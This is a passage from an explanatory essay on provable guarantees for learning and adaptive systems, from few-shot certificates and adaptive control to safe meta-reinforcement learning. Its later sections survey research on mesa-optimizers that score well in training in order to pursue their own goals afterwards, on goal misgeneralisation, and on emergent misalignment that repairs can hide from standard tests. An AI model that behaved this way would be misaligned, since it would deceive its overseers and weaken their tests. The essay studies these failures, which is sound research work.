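Rezk, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Model Diffusion for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, found a way to get a guarantee for one task from the same few examples the system learns from, by limiting what the system can learn. They start with a large pre-trained model and train a small add-on for each of many earlier tasks. A generative model then learns what these add-ons look like and produces new ones. In the image experiments it produced 20,000, all fixed before the new task arrived. To adapt, the system tries them all on the support examples and keeps the one with the lowest error.

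Because the list is finite, a classic bound applies. If |Θ| is the number of candidates and n is now the number of support examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ error on the support examples + √[ln(|Θ|/δ) / (2n)]

The bound holds for all the candidates at once, so it holds for the one the system picks. For 20,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and five classes, the added term is 1.14 with one photograph per class, 0.57 with four and 0.28 with 16 (n = 80). This agrees with the experiments, where the certificates became better than random guessing (an error of 80%) at four photographs per class.

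With 16 per class, nearly every task got a certificate better than guessing:

| Photographs of | Median certified error | Average error on test images | Average error after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 36% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Textures | 42% | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Aircraft | 61% | 38.6% | 34.4% |
| Flowers | 40% | 15.1% | 4.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning never produced a useful certificate, because its median bounds were all above 2.5. But the guarantee comes with a loss of accuracy, which Rezk and colleagues call small compared with the improvement in certification. That seems fair for birds, but for flowers the error is nearly four times as high. A customer who only needs the system to work would probably choose fine-tuning and test it on some extra photographs.

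The method also produced certificates for a small language model that adapts to individual users. The certificates were useful on 99% of title-writing tasks and 65% of film-tagging tasks, but only 15% of tasks that involved predicting product ratings. Ordinary fine-tuning produced no useful certificates for any of the three types of task.

The robot could not use this method directly, because a delivery attempt tests only the policy the robot used on that attempt, whereas a labelled photograph can test all 20,000 candidates. The robot would need a reliable way to work out from five recorded attempts how the other 19,999 policies would have done.

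### When customers come from elsewhere

In experiments, systems often adapt much less well to new kinds of task than to new examples of familiar ones, so the assumption of a single task distribution matters a lot in practice. Suppose the maker has correctly shown that the robot fails at no more than 5% of warehouses like those it tested, but 20% of new customers have a kind of building that was never in the tests. In the worst case the robot fails at all of these, and its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%. Testing more of the original kind of warehouse would reduce the 5% but not the 20 points that come from the new kind of building.

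If only the proportions of each kind of building have changed, the maker can reweight the test results. Suppose the robot fails 20% of the time on slick floors and 2% of the time elsewhere. If 10% of the test warehouses had slick floors, its failure rate in the tests is 3.8%. If 40% of customers have slick floors, reweighting gives 9.2%. Park and colleagues cite methods that do this for prediction sets when the examples within a task change, provided that the weights are known or can be estimated well. Reweighting also works for whole tasks, but it makes the estimate less precise. If six of 60 tested warehouses had slick floors, each of those six would get a weight of 4 and each of the other 54 a weight of 2/3, so the 60 would be worth about as much as 30 drawn from the customers' warehouses. Reweighting can't help with a kind of building that the maker never tested.

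The certificate of Rezk and colleagues is less vulnerable, because its proof doesn't assume that the new task resembles the earlier ones, only that the support examples and the later examples are independent draws from the same task. If the task is unlike anything in training, none of the 20,000 candidates will fit the support examples well, and the certified error will be high, but the certificate will still be valid. To test this, the researchers built candidates from one collection of bird photographs and applied them to another with different species. With 128 photographs per class, the certified error was only about 6 percentage points above the error they measured. The certificate would still fail if conditions at the site changed after the robot had collected its examples.

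Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, dropped the task distribution altogether. In their setting tasks arrive one after another, and an adversary may choose them. After each task, the learner moves its starting point towards the solution that would have been best for that task. The theorem bounds the regret, which here is the learner's total loss on a task minus the loss of the best fixed choice for that task. Leaving out constant factors, the average regret over T tasks with m steps each is at most

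(D* + D · ln T / (D* · T)) · √m

where D is the width of the whole range of possible choices, and D* is the width of the part that contains the best choices for the tasks that actually arrived. If the robot can brake between 1 and 6 metres from the shelf, D is 5. If the best distance in every warehouse lies between 3 and 4 metres, D* is 1. After 100 warehouses the bracket is about 1.2, compared with 5 for a robot that learns each site from scratch. The robot doesn't need to know D* in advance, and if the warehouses have nothing in common, it does little worse than it would have done without meta-learning. Khodak and colleagues also proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions.

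The proof requires a convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped one with no separate valleys. The squared error of a single braking distance is convex, but the loss of a neural network generally isn't. The learner also has to keep updating its starting point from one customer to the next, so the maker can't combine this guarantee with a certificate for a frozen learner. And since the regret is an average over tasks, a robot could injure someone at its 300th warehouse and still satisfy the bound. To rule out such an accident at every site, the maker needs a proof that covers the worst case.

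## Proofs that hold throughout adaptation

A proof that covers the worst case has to hold in every state the learner may pass through, including those in which it is still wrong about its task. The bounds in the previous section cover only averages or most tasks. Adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with self-adjusting controllers, has a standard method for worst-case proofs. The engineer looks for a single quantity that combines the physical state with the learner's current error, and proves that it can never increase.

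### A load that pulls the robot off centre

Suppose that an uneven load pulls the warehouse robot away from the centre line of an aisle, and that the pull gets stronger the further off centre the robot is. Let x be its distance from the centre line in metres and x′ the rate at which x changes:

x′ = θx + u

Here θ is an unknown number that depends on the load (it no longer stands for a network's weights), and u is the steering correction. If the robot knew θ, it could choose u = −θx − kx for some positive k. That would leave x′ = −kx, and x would shrink to zero. Since it doesn't know θ, it uses an estimate θ̂ and adjusts the estimate as it drives:

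u = −θ̂x − kx

θ̂′ = γx²

The number γ sets how fast the robot learns. Putting u into the first equation gives

x′ = (θ − θ̂)x − kx

If the estimate is too low by more than k, the robot moves further off centre. So it would be false to claim that x always shrinks. But consider

V = x²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

The first term grows with the robot's distance from the centre line, and the second with the error in its estimate. Since θ is constant, the rate of change of V is

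V′ = x · x′ − (θ − θ̂) · θ̂′/γ

= (θ − θ̂)x² − kx² − (θ − θ̂)x²

= −kx²

The two terms with the unknown error cancel, which is why the update is γx². V therefore never increases, whatever the values of θ and θ̂. Engineers call a function like V a Lyapunov function.

Two conclusions follow. Neither term of V can be negative, so x²/2 can never exceed the value of V at the start. If x₀ and θ̂₀ are the starting values, then at every moment

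|x| ≤ √(x₀² + (θ − θ̂₀)²/γ)

The error in the estimate stays within a similar limit. The robot also returns to the centre line in the long run. V falls at the rate kx², and x can't change arbitrarily fast, so each time the robot strayed by a given distance, V would fall by at least some minimum amount. Since V can't go below zero, the robot can't keep straying that far.

### Large swings and wrong estimates

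In this simple case we can also work out exactly what the robot does, because x² + (θ − θ̂ − k)²/γ stays constant. The table assumes that θ = 3, k = 1 and the robot starts 10 centimetres off centre:

| Starting estimate | γ | Limit from the proof | Furthest from centre | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 m | 2.00 m | 4.00 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.32 m | 0.22 m | 4.24 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.51 m | 0.10 m | 2.51 |

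In the first row, the robot swings out to two metres after about 1.8 seconds. In an aisle three metres wide, it would hit the shelves before it had learned to steer. This is consistent with the proof, since x stays bounded and would go to zero if there were no shelves.

The final estimate is wrong in every row. The update depends on x, so learning stops when the robot reaches the centre line, whether or not θ̂ has reached θ. In the last row the estimate was already good enough for the steering to work, and the robot learned almost nothing more.

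To use the proof to certify that the robot is safe while it learns, the maker needs a limit on how wrong the first estimate can be. If every permitted load has a θ between 0 and 3, then with γ = 100 a robot that starts within 10 centimetres of the centre line always stays within 32 centimetres of it.

A larger γ would tighten this limit further, but real sensors are noisy. The update squares the measured distance, so noise can push the estimate up but never down. Over a long shift, the estimate would keep rising and the steering corrections would become sharper. With any delay in the steering, the robot would eventually start swinging from side to side. The proof excludes this only because it assumes perfect measurements and instant steering.

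To ensure that its estimate reaches the true value, a controller has to keep disturbing the system enough to reveal that value, a condition known as persistent excitation. *A Meta-Learning Control Algorithm with Provable Finite-Time Guarantees* (Muthirayan and Khargonekar, 2020) presents an algorithm that adds small perturbations to the control signal for this purpose and learns a better starting estimate from one task to the next. But the paper proves only that the total violation of the limits on the control signal grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T steps. The average violation per step shrinks as T grows, but any single step may break the limit. *Learning in dynamical systems with guarantees* (Musavi, 2025) gives conditions under which a learner can identify the unknown parameters without such deliberate exploration.

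### Twelve coefficients in a strong wind

Few real machines have just one unknown number. The force of the wind on a drone depends on its speed and tilt in ways that engineers can't easily write down. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, used meta-learning to bring this problem close to the simple one above. They approximate the unknown force as

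f ≈ φ · a

where φ is a set of features that a neural network computes from the drone's motion, and a is a list of 12 coefficients that depends on the wind. The network learns φ before the flight and then stays fixed. In the air, only the coefficients change.

The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, two in each of six steady winds of up to 22 km/h. For each wind, the outer loop fits the coefficients to one batch of data and improves the features on another. A drone leans into the wind, so the network could have inferred the wind from the tilt, and the coefficients would not have had to adapt, much like the networks that ignored their support examples. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to predict the wind from the features, and trained the features to make that prediction difficult.

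In flight, three terms update the coefficients:

- A correction based on the drone's deviation from its planned path. It does the job of γx² in the robot's case, and cancels the unknown error in the proof in the same way.
- A correction based on the difference between the predicted and the measured force.
- A steady pull towards zero, with strength λ. It prevents the kind of endless drift that noise causes in the robot's estimate, and the proof no longer needs persistent excitation.

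O'Connell and colleagues proved that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

C₁ · |d| + C₂ · |ε| + C₃ · (λ|a| + |a′|)

where d is the part of the force that the features can't represent, ε is the measurement noise, a′ is the rate at which the right coefficients change with the wind, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. Each quantity takes its largest value during the flight. Unlike x in the robot's case, the error need not go to zero. Even with perfect features, no noise and a steady wind, the term λ|a| remains, as the price of the pull towards zero.

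In the experiments, a drone flew six laps of a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. Its average distance from the planned path, in centimetres, was:

| Controller | No wind | 15 km/h | 31 km/h | 44 km/h | Varying, 22 to 39 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1, an adaptive method | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI, another adaptive method | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
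| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The strongest wind was twice as fast as any in the training data. The learned features helped, since the same update rule without them did worse than INDI in the two hardest conditions. The 85-centimetre-wide drone also flew through gates 110 centimetres wide in a lighter wind.

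The 8.7 centimetres is a measurement that the theorem could not have predicted. Anyone certifying the drone for flight would want a limit in centimetres, but calculating one requires a value for d in winds that the drone has never flown in. The proof also assumes that control is continuous and that the motors deliver whatever force the controller requests. The real drone updated its commands 50 times per second, with a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds, and its motors have a maximum thrust.

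O'Connell and colleagues chose not to adapt the whole network in flight, partly because doing so could produce unpredictable outputs and make the drone unstable. The restriction also made the proof possible, because the unknown coefficients enter the equations as simply as θ does.

### Starting from a policy that is safe everywhere

Many learners work by trial and error, without equations of motion. For these, *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) derives a guarantee from three assumptions: the developer has a simulator in which accidents do no harm, the new task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and a single policy satisfies the safety constraint on every task with a margin ξ.

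During training, the algorithm collects enough simulated tasks that almost any new task will closely resemble one of them. It finds a nearly optimal policy for each, and one cautious policy that is safe on all of them. On the new task it then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the cautious policy only.
2. Pick the stored policy with the highest predicted reward as the candidate.
3. Compare the rewards and safety costs observed so far with the values predicted for the candidate's task. If they differ by more than chance would explain, discard the candidate and pick another.
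4. If they agree for long enough, run the candidate in a small share of attempts and the cautious policy in the rest.
5. Keep checking, and raise the candidate's share as the evidence accumulates.

Ni and Kamgarpour proved that, with high probability, every mixture along the way satisfies the constraint. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the experience needed to get within ε of the best safe policy is

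C · H⁵ / (ξ² · ε²)

where C is the number of tasks needed to represent the distribution, and H is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. They also constructed families of tasks on which no algorithm can manage with less, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the safety margin therefore makes the hardest cases at least four times as expensive, and a cleverer algorithm can't avoid that.

In the experiment, an agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid, and its moves sometimes failed at random. The tasks differed only in how often this happened. The best route was a shortcut between two hazards when failures were rare and a detour along the edge when they were common. On ten test tasks, the new algorithm and three older ones all respected the constraint, and the new one lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the older ones.

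"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than in the robot's steering proof. The constraint limits an average cost, so a mixture can satisfy it even if the candidate is dangerous, as long as the candidate runs rarely enough. The maker can't demand zero collisions either, because no policy can have fewer than zero and so none could have a margin. If the maker allows an average of 0.1 collisions per attempt, the margin is at most 0.1. Tightening the allowance to 0.01 multiplies the experience needed by at least 100. (Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee is still stronger than some others. The method of Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, also limits an average cost, but its updates can break the limit, and the algorithm then has to search backwards for a smaller step.)

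The guarantee would be of little use to a robot with five attempts. The algorithm's rule for step 4 requires at least 32 · ln(4K/δ) attempts with the cautious policy, where K is the total number of attempts and δ controls the risk of error. For 95% confidence in the whole theorem, that is more than 400 attempts. The robot would use the cautious policy for all five of its attempts, so it would stay safe but learn nothing.

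### Choosing controllers from a finite map

Another option is to do all the training before a new task arrives. In *Provably Safe Model-Based Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Fatnassi and colleagues (2021) train a set of neural-network controllers. For each new task, their method selects some of them and combines them into one provably safe controller.

The proof depends on a finite-state abstraction, a simplified model that divides the continuous range of positions and speeds into a limited number of regions. For the warehouse robot, such a model would list, for each region and each kind of controller, all the regions the robot might enter next. A computer can then search the list for a sequence of controllers that takes the robot to the packing table without risk of entering a region with an obstacle. If the list includes every possible movement, the result also holds for the real robot.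 Sun and colleagues' abstraction covers the robot's behaviour under all possible network weights, so they can build it before training. They tested the method on a wheeled robot in cluttered spaces that were not in its training data.

The method works only if the new task is specified when it makes its choice. The proof would not account for a pallet missing from the map. The number of regions also grows quickly, because each added variable multiplies it. A floor of 20 by 30 metres, divided into 10-centimetre squares with 36 headings and 10 speeds, has 21.6 million regions.

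### Every set of weights that training could reach

When a system learns by changing its weights, a verifier can try to enclose all the weights it could end up with. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea mainly to protect against tampering with training data. The verifier specifies the possible datasets, such as all those that differ from the original in at most ten examples. The method then computes a set Θ that contains the weights produced by training on any of them. If a property holds for all weights in Θ, it holds for the trained model, whichever of these datasets it was trained on. For a learner, this is the claim of bounded conduct, with possible datasets in place of possible experiences.

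The proof assumes that the starting weights, the order of the data, and settings such as the step size are fixed. This suits a robot that leaves the factory with known weights and takes a known number of training steps. But the robot's behaviour affects what it records, so the maker has to choose a set of possible data that includes anything the robot might record.

The earlier robot that adjusts only its braking distance b, starting from 2 metres, shows how the method works. Each step moves b halfway towards y, the distance that the floor seems to require:

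b ← b − 0.25 · 2(b − y)

Suppose that y can be anything from 3.5 to 4.5 metres at each step. The simplest version of the method keeps one interval for each weight. It first works out the range of the gradient 2(b − y), and then combines that range with the range of b:

| Steps | True range of b | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 to 3.25 m | 2.75 to 3.25 m |
| 2 | 3.13 to 3.88 m | 2.88 to 4.13 m |
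| 3 | 3.31 to 4.19 m | 2.56 to 4.94 m |
| 5 | 3.45 to 4.42 m | 0.64 to 7.23 m |

After five steps the robot always brakes at least 3 metres from the shelf, but interval arithmetic can't confirm this because it subtracts the largest gradient from the smallest b, although the largest gradient occurs only when b is at its largest. The result is still a valid enclosure, but it soon becomes too wide to be useful.

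Sosnin and colleagues also describe a more precise version that writes the entire training run as one optimisation problem. This avoids the error, but such problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all of them quickly as they grow. The interval version typically less than doubles the computation needed for training, but it often gives meaningful guarantees only with large batches of data or few passes through the data. It therefore works relatively well for a learner that takes only a few steps, because the intervals have less time to widen.

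### When a learned stability function is a proof

Finding a Lyapunov function by hand, as for the drifting robot, is seldom possible for complicated systems. Researchers therefore train neural networks to act as Lyapunov functions. The network V has to satisfy three conditions, where x = 0 is the state in which the system should settle:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else in the region of interest
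- V′(x) < 0 everywhere else in the region, as the system moves

The training loss adds up the violations of the Lyapunov conditions at a sample of points. A network trained for one system may fail for another, for example when new solar panels change the behaviour of a local power grid. Jena, Kalathil and Xie (2023), in *Meta-Learning-Based Adaptive Stability Certificates for Dynamical Systems*, used MAML to find a starting network that adapts to a changed system from a few samples. The starting network isn't a valid Lyapunov function for any of the test systems, but in their pendulum example a single gradient step brought it much closer to being one.

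A low loss after adaptation doesn't prove stability, because the conditions could fail between the sampled points. Jena and colleagues therefore check the adapted network on a fine grid. Suppose V′ changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every point in the region is within τ of a grid point. If V′ is below −Kτ at every grid point, it is below zero everywhere in the region. With K = 2 and τ = 0.05, V′ must be below −0.1 at each grid point.

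With this check, the adapted function can be a proof, but only if K is a proven limit and not an estimate from samples. The verifier also has to know how the system moves at every grid point, since V′ depends on it, and a few samples from a changed system don't provide that. The check can't succeed very close to x = 0, because V′ approaches zero there, so it can show at best that the system gets close to the settled state. The grid also becomes impractical for larger systems. With 21 points per variable, two variables need 441 points and ten need about 17 trillion.

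The drifting robot's V covered the whole process of learning because it included the robot's error about θ. Jena and colleagues' function covers only a system whose parameters have changed but are now constant. If the parameters change again, the verifier has to adapt the function and check it again, and the proof does not cover the time in between.

In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) train a function that uses the physical state and the agent's beliefs about its task to estimate the probability that the agent will avoid unsafe regions forever. The agent uses this function to filter out dangerous actions. But the function is also learned, so its estimates carry no guarantee unless someone proves a limit on their error.

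### How far these methods reach

Each of these proofs needs a model of how tasks can differ, such as an unknown number in an equation, a simulator with a known distribution or a set of possible datasets. Engineers can write such a model for a drone because physics limits how wind can affect it. Nobody has a comparable model of all the code repositories or customers that a language-model agent might encounter.

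The method of Sosnin and colleagues comes closest to working for large language models, because it needs a description of the data but not of the world, but it still falls far short. Sosnin and colleagues concentrate on simple feed-forward networks. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, gives loose intervals, and the precise version of the method can't represent it exactly. That version also needs a copy of every weight for each training step, so 100 steps with a model of 7 billion weights would require 700 billion variables for the weights alone. A bound on the weights also doesn't cover what an agent learns through its input or its notes.

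In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) present a method that they say extends to fine-tuning language models. A developer writes the safety rules as a finite-state machine, a program with a fixed list of states and transitions. The machine monitors the agent and adjusts its reward. Their agents committed close to the minimum number of violations, which is a good experimental result but not a proof.

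For a language-model agent, it is easier to prove properties of the harness than of the model. If the harness blocks every refund above $100 that lacks a manager's approval, the limit holds whatever the model has learned, provided that the agent has no other way to pay. The speed limiter on the warehouse robot works the same way. But the harness can enforce only rules that a program can check, which include a refund limit but not a ban on misleading the customer.

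## What the learner pursues and how experience changes it

When a harness can't check a behavior, a verifier has to study the learning procedure itself to find out what it aims at and what else changes when the system learns.

### Forecasting a coin

The easiest procedures to study are those for tasks with a known best solution. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives the best forecast for the next toss:

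(h + 1) / (n + 2)

After three heads in four tosses, the best forecast is 4/6, or about 67%. A learner that copied the observed frequency would forecast 75%.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained small recurrent networks on 14 kinds of task with known solutions. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin. In the other four, the network repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. For the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the ideal learner the same observations and measured how far their forecasts differed at each of 20 steps. For the slot machines, they compared total rewards, because several policies can be equally good. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal learners. This supports Ortega and colleagues' argument that such training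 leads to Bayesian behaviour, at least on simple tasks.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the network's internal states with the ideal learner's, because two systems can make the same forecasts through different computations. The ideal coin learner needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers trained a second network to translate each hidden state into the ideal learner's state, and the translated state nearly always led to the same forecast.

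Translating from the ideal learner's states to the network's was less accurate. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the ideal learner in the same state, but the network may store them as two different states, and then the ideal learner's state isn't enough to determine which one the network is in. The trained networks therefore probably store more information than the task requires.

Even untrained networks often passed the first part of this test. A large random network ends up in a different state after almost every history, so a translator can recover the number of heads even though the network has learned nothing. A verifier who finds the right information inside a network still has to show that the network uses it.

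### Optimal for the wrong coins

Mikulik and colleagues point out that their result depends on the network being able to represent the best solution and on training reaching it. For most real tasks nobody can calculate the best solution, so nobody can check whether these conditions hold. Their method could still compare two learners, but only on a sample of histories, which would have to cover enough of what the learners might experience.

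A learner can also be Bayes-optimal and still badly wrong. Suppose all the coins in training had a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value in that range equally likely. The customer's coin has heads on both sides. After 20 heads, the ideal learner for the training coins gives heads a probability of only 57% on the next toss, and further tosses can never raise this above 60%.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes this as a general weakness. Bayes-optimal agents act in unfamiliar situations as though they knew the odds, and they consider only the average return. A robot like this would accept a rare crash in exchange for slightly faster deliveries, unless the reward penalized crashes heavily enough. The researchers changed the training so that agents became sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge, but they tested this only on basic decision problems.

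An identification made at one point in training may also be wrong later, as Raventós and colleagues' experiments with transformers suggest. There is no known ideal learner to compare with a customer-service agent, partly because nobody has written down exactly what such an agent should aim for.

### A learner with another objective

Training can produce a system that competently pursues a goal its developer never intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument for this. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for a way to do so.

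Training is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that score well. If the resulting network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. The developer chooses the training objective, but nobody writes down the objective that the network's own search uses.

The first step of the argument is that varied tasks favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues measure search in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Let P be the total search done by training, N the number of different tasks, x the search that the network does on each task, and f(x) the cost of building a network that can do it. Each task then benefits from

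(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². With ten tasks, the best combination is half a bit of search by the network and nearly 100 bits of tuning by training. With 200 tasks, it is 10 bits of search by the network and no tuning. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, one of which is that every task needs a completely different policy. Warehouses, however, have enough in common for meta-learning to work.

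Training scores a network by its outputs, so it can't separate objectives that lead to the same outputs. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same score. They would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects.

For systems that keep learning, more experience can have the same effect as a new maze. A robot may know only one way to reach its objective, and that way may happen to be harmless. Once the robot has run long enough to discover a more complicated way, it may stop behaving well. Hubinger and colleagues also count longer running time and additional memories as departures from training conditions.

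In the most worrying case, the system's objective extends beyond training, and the system knows what training rewards and expects training to end. It might then score well during training so that it can pursue its own objective afterward, so passing a test would be poor evidence about it. Hubinger and colleagues present this analysis as speculative, and said in 2019 that systems at that time did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers.

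One objection is that nobody has a precise general definition of an optimizer, which makes the claim hard to test. Another is that a system can learn quickly without an internal objective, so the argument doesn't establish that fast learners have hidden goals. Hubinger and colleagues named RL² and similar work by Wang and colleagues as the closest research to producing mesa-optimizers. Yet the ideal coin learner only counts heads and tails and applies a formula, without representing a goal. Mikulik, one of Hubinger's coauthors, helped show that a meta-trained network can behave almost exactly like that learner.

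A verifier can avoid the question of what the system represents and ask only what its behaviour achieves.

### Fast routes to the wrong place

Suppose the packing table stands beside the loading door in every training warehouse, but the two are far apart in a new one. A robot that wanders and finds neither has failed to carry over its skill. If it quickly learns an excellent route to the loading door instead of the packing table, its skill has carried over but its goal has not. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the first failure capability misgeneralisation and the second goal misgeneralisation.

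The paper warns that measures that reduce the first can worsen the second. If the robot has the wrong goal, a better map of the warehouse only helps it reach the loading door sooner. Scoring each attempt could correct the robot, but only if its learning procedure uses the score to revise its destination as well as its route.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated the failure in agents trained on Procgen, a set of program-generated environments whose variety is meant to make agents generalise well. The agents still failed in slightly modified versions of these environments. More diverse training could reduce the problem by helping agents distinguish the real source of reward from things that usually accompanied it.

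How the developer uses that diversity also matters. Suppose the table and the door are apart in one training warehouse in 100, and a robot that heads for the door scores 0 there instead of 1. Its average score is only 0.01 lower, so training may stop before fixing the fault. But its regret in that warehouse is 1, the largest possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proved that nearly maximising the average score allows goal misgeneralisation, while nearly minimising the worst expected regret does not. In grid worlds, methods that train on regret were also more robust than training on randomly varied environments, although they didn't always find the policy the theorem requires.

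These experiments show that the failure happens in simple worlds, but not how common it is in commercial systems. The maker of a warehouse robot could test for it by separating things that always occurred together in training.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Learning can also change behavior unrelated to the task. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported this in OpenAI's GPT-4o after the model was fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller dataset, using only insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) says the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to get quick cash. In the same experiment, training on matched control data did not have this effect, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026).

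Most later studies reused the original test. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that without the coherence condition, the measured rate of misalignment would rise whenever a model became less fluent.

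The usual version has only eight questions. Rao and colleagues asked each one 50 times per test, for a total of 400 answers. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, those 400 provide only about as much evidence about other questions as 25 independent answers would. One of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck. As *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out, a model trained on risky financial advice can fail that question while staying within the subject it was trained on.

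Domingues and colleagues designed a broader test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad conduct. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested every model before and after. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, and for 12 of the datasets they trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. If r is the rate of bad conduct before and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

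(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

It has the same form as the normalised gain, but here 1 is the worst possible result. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
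| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The controls hardly changed, so the bad answers in the training data caused most of the shift, rather than fine-tuning itself. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, because some items count a wrong answer as bad conduct. The deception figures also look larger than the underlying changes, because the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of cases before training. For example, a shift of 0.425 from a starting rate of 60% means a rise to 77%.

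Qwen3.8-27B's behavior barely changed, but a different fine-tuning method might change it more. The method used here added small sets of weights, which reached the attention layers in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

It is unclear whether stronger models are at greater risk. In an interview summarised by Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, argued that they are. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, and the two newest models they tested changed least. They tested only models with published weights. They also trained each model only once on each dataset, so random variation in training may explain some of the differences.

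### Failed replications and hidden effects

The original dataset doesn't always reproduce the original effect. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the standard eight questions, although their behaviour still shifted by 0.18 in discrimination. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* cites an earlier study in which insecure code produced the effect only in the versions of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models specialised for programming.

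Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect with risky financial advice but found that its apparent rapid reversal depended largely on the length of the training answers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again.

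Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of misalignment, including this kind, need better datasets and stronger causal evidence before anyone bases deployment or regulation on them. Such studies should control for length, for example.

Looking inside the models has helped somewhat. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that adding a certain pattern to the internal signals of an unaltered model made it more misaligned, and a stronger pattern had a larger effect. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the signal themselves. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A tester might use this to choose revealing questions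 in advance. Earlier work had also linked misalignment to a sudden turn in the weights, but this turn appeared only in Rao and colleagues' first phase of training, so a monitor that relied on it could miss a later change.

Attempts to repair misalignment can also hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three repairs: mixing in harmless data, training afterwards on examples of good conduct, and changing the prompts used in training. It found that each could make a model pass the standard tests while leaving it misaligned in certain contexts, which can be hard to predict.

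### The same effect from the input

Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow examples in a model's input can also produce broad misalignment, without any change to the model's weights.

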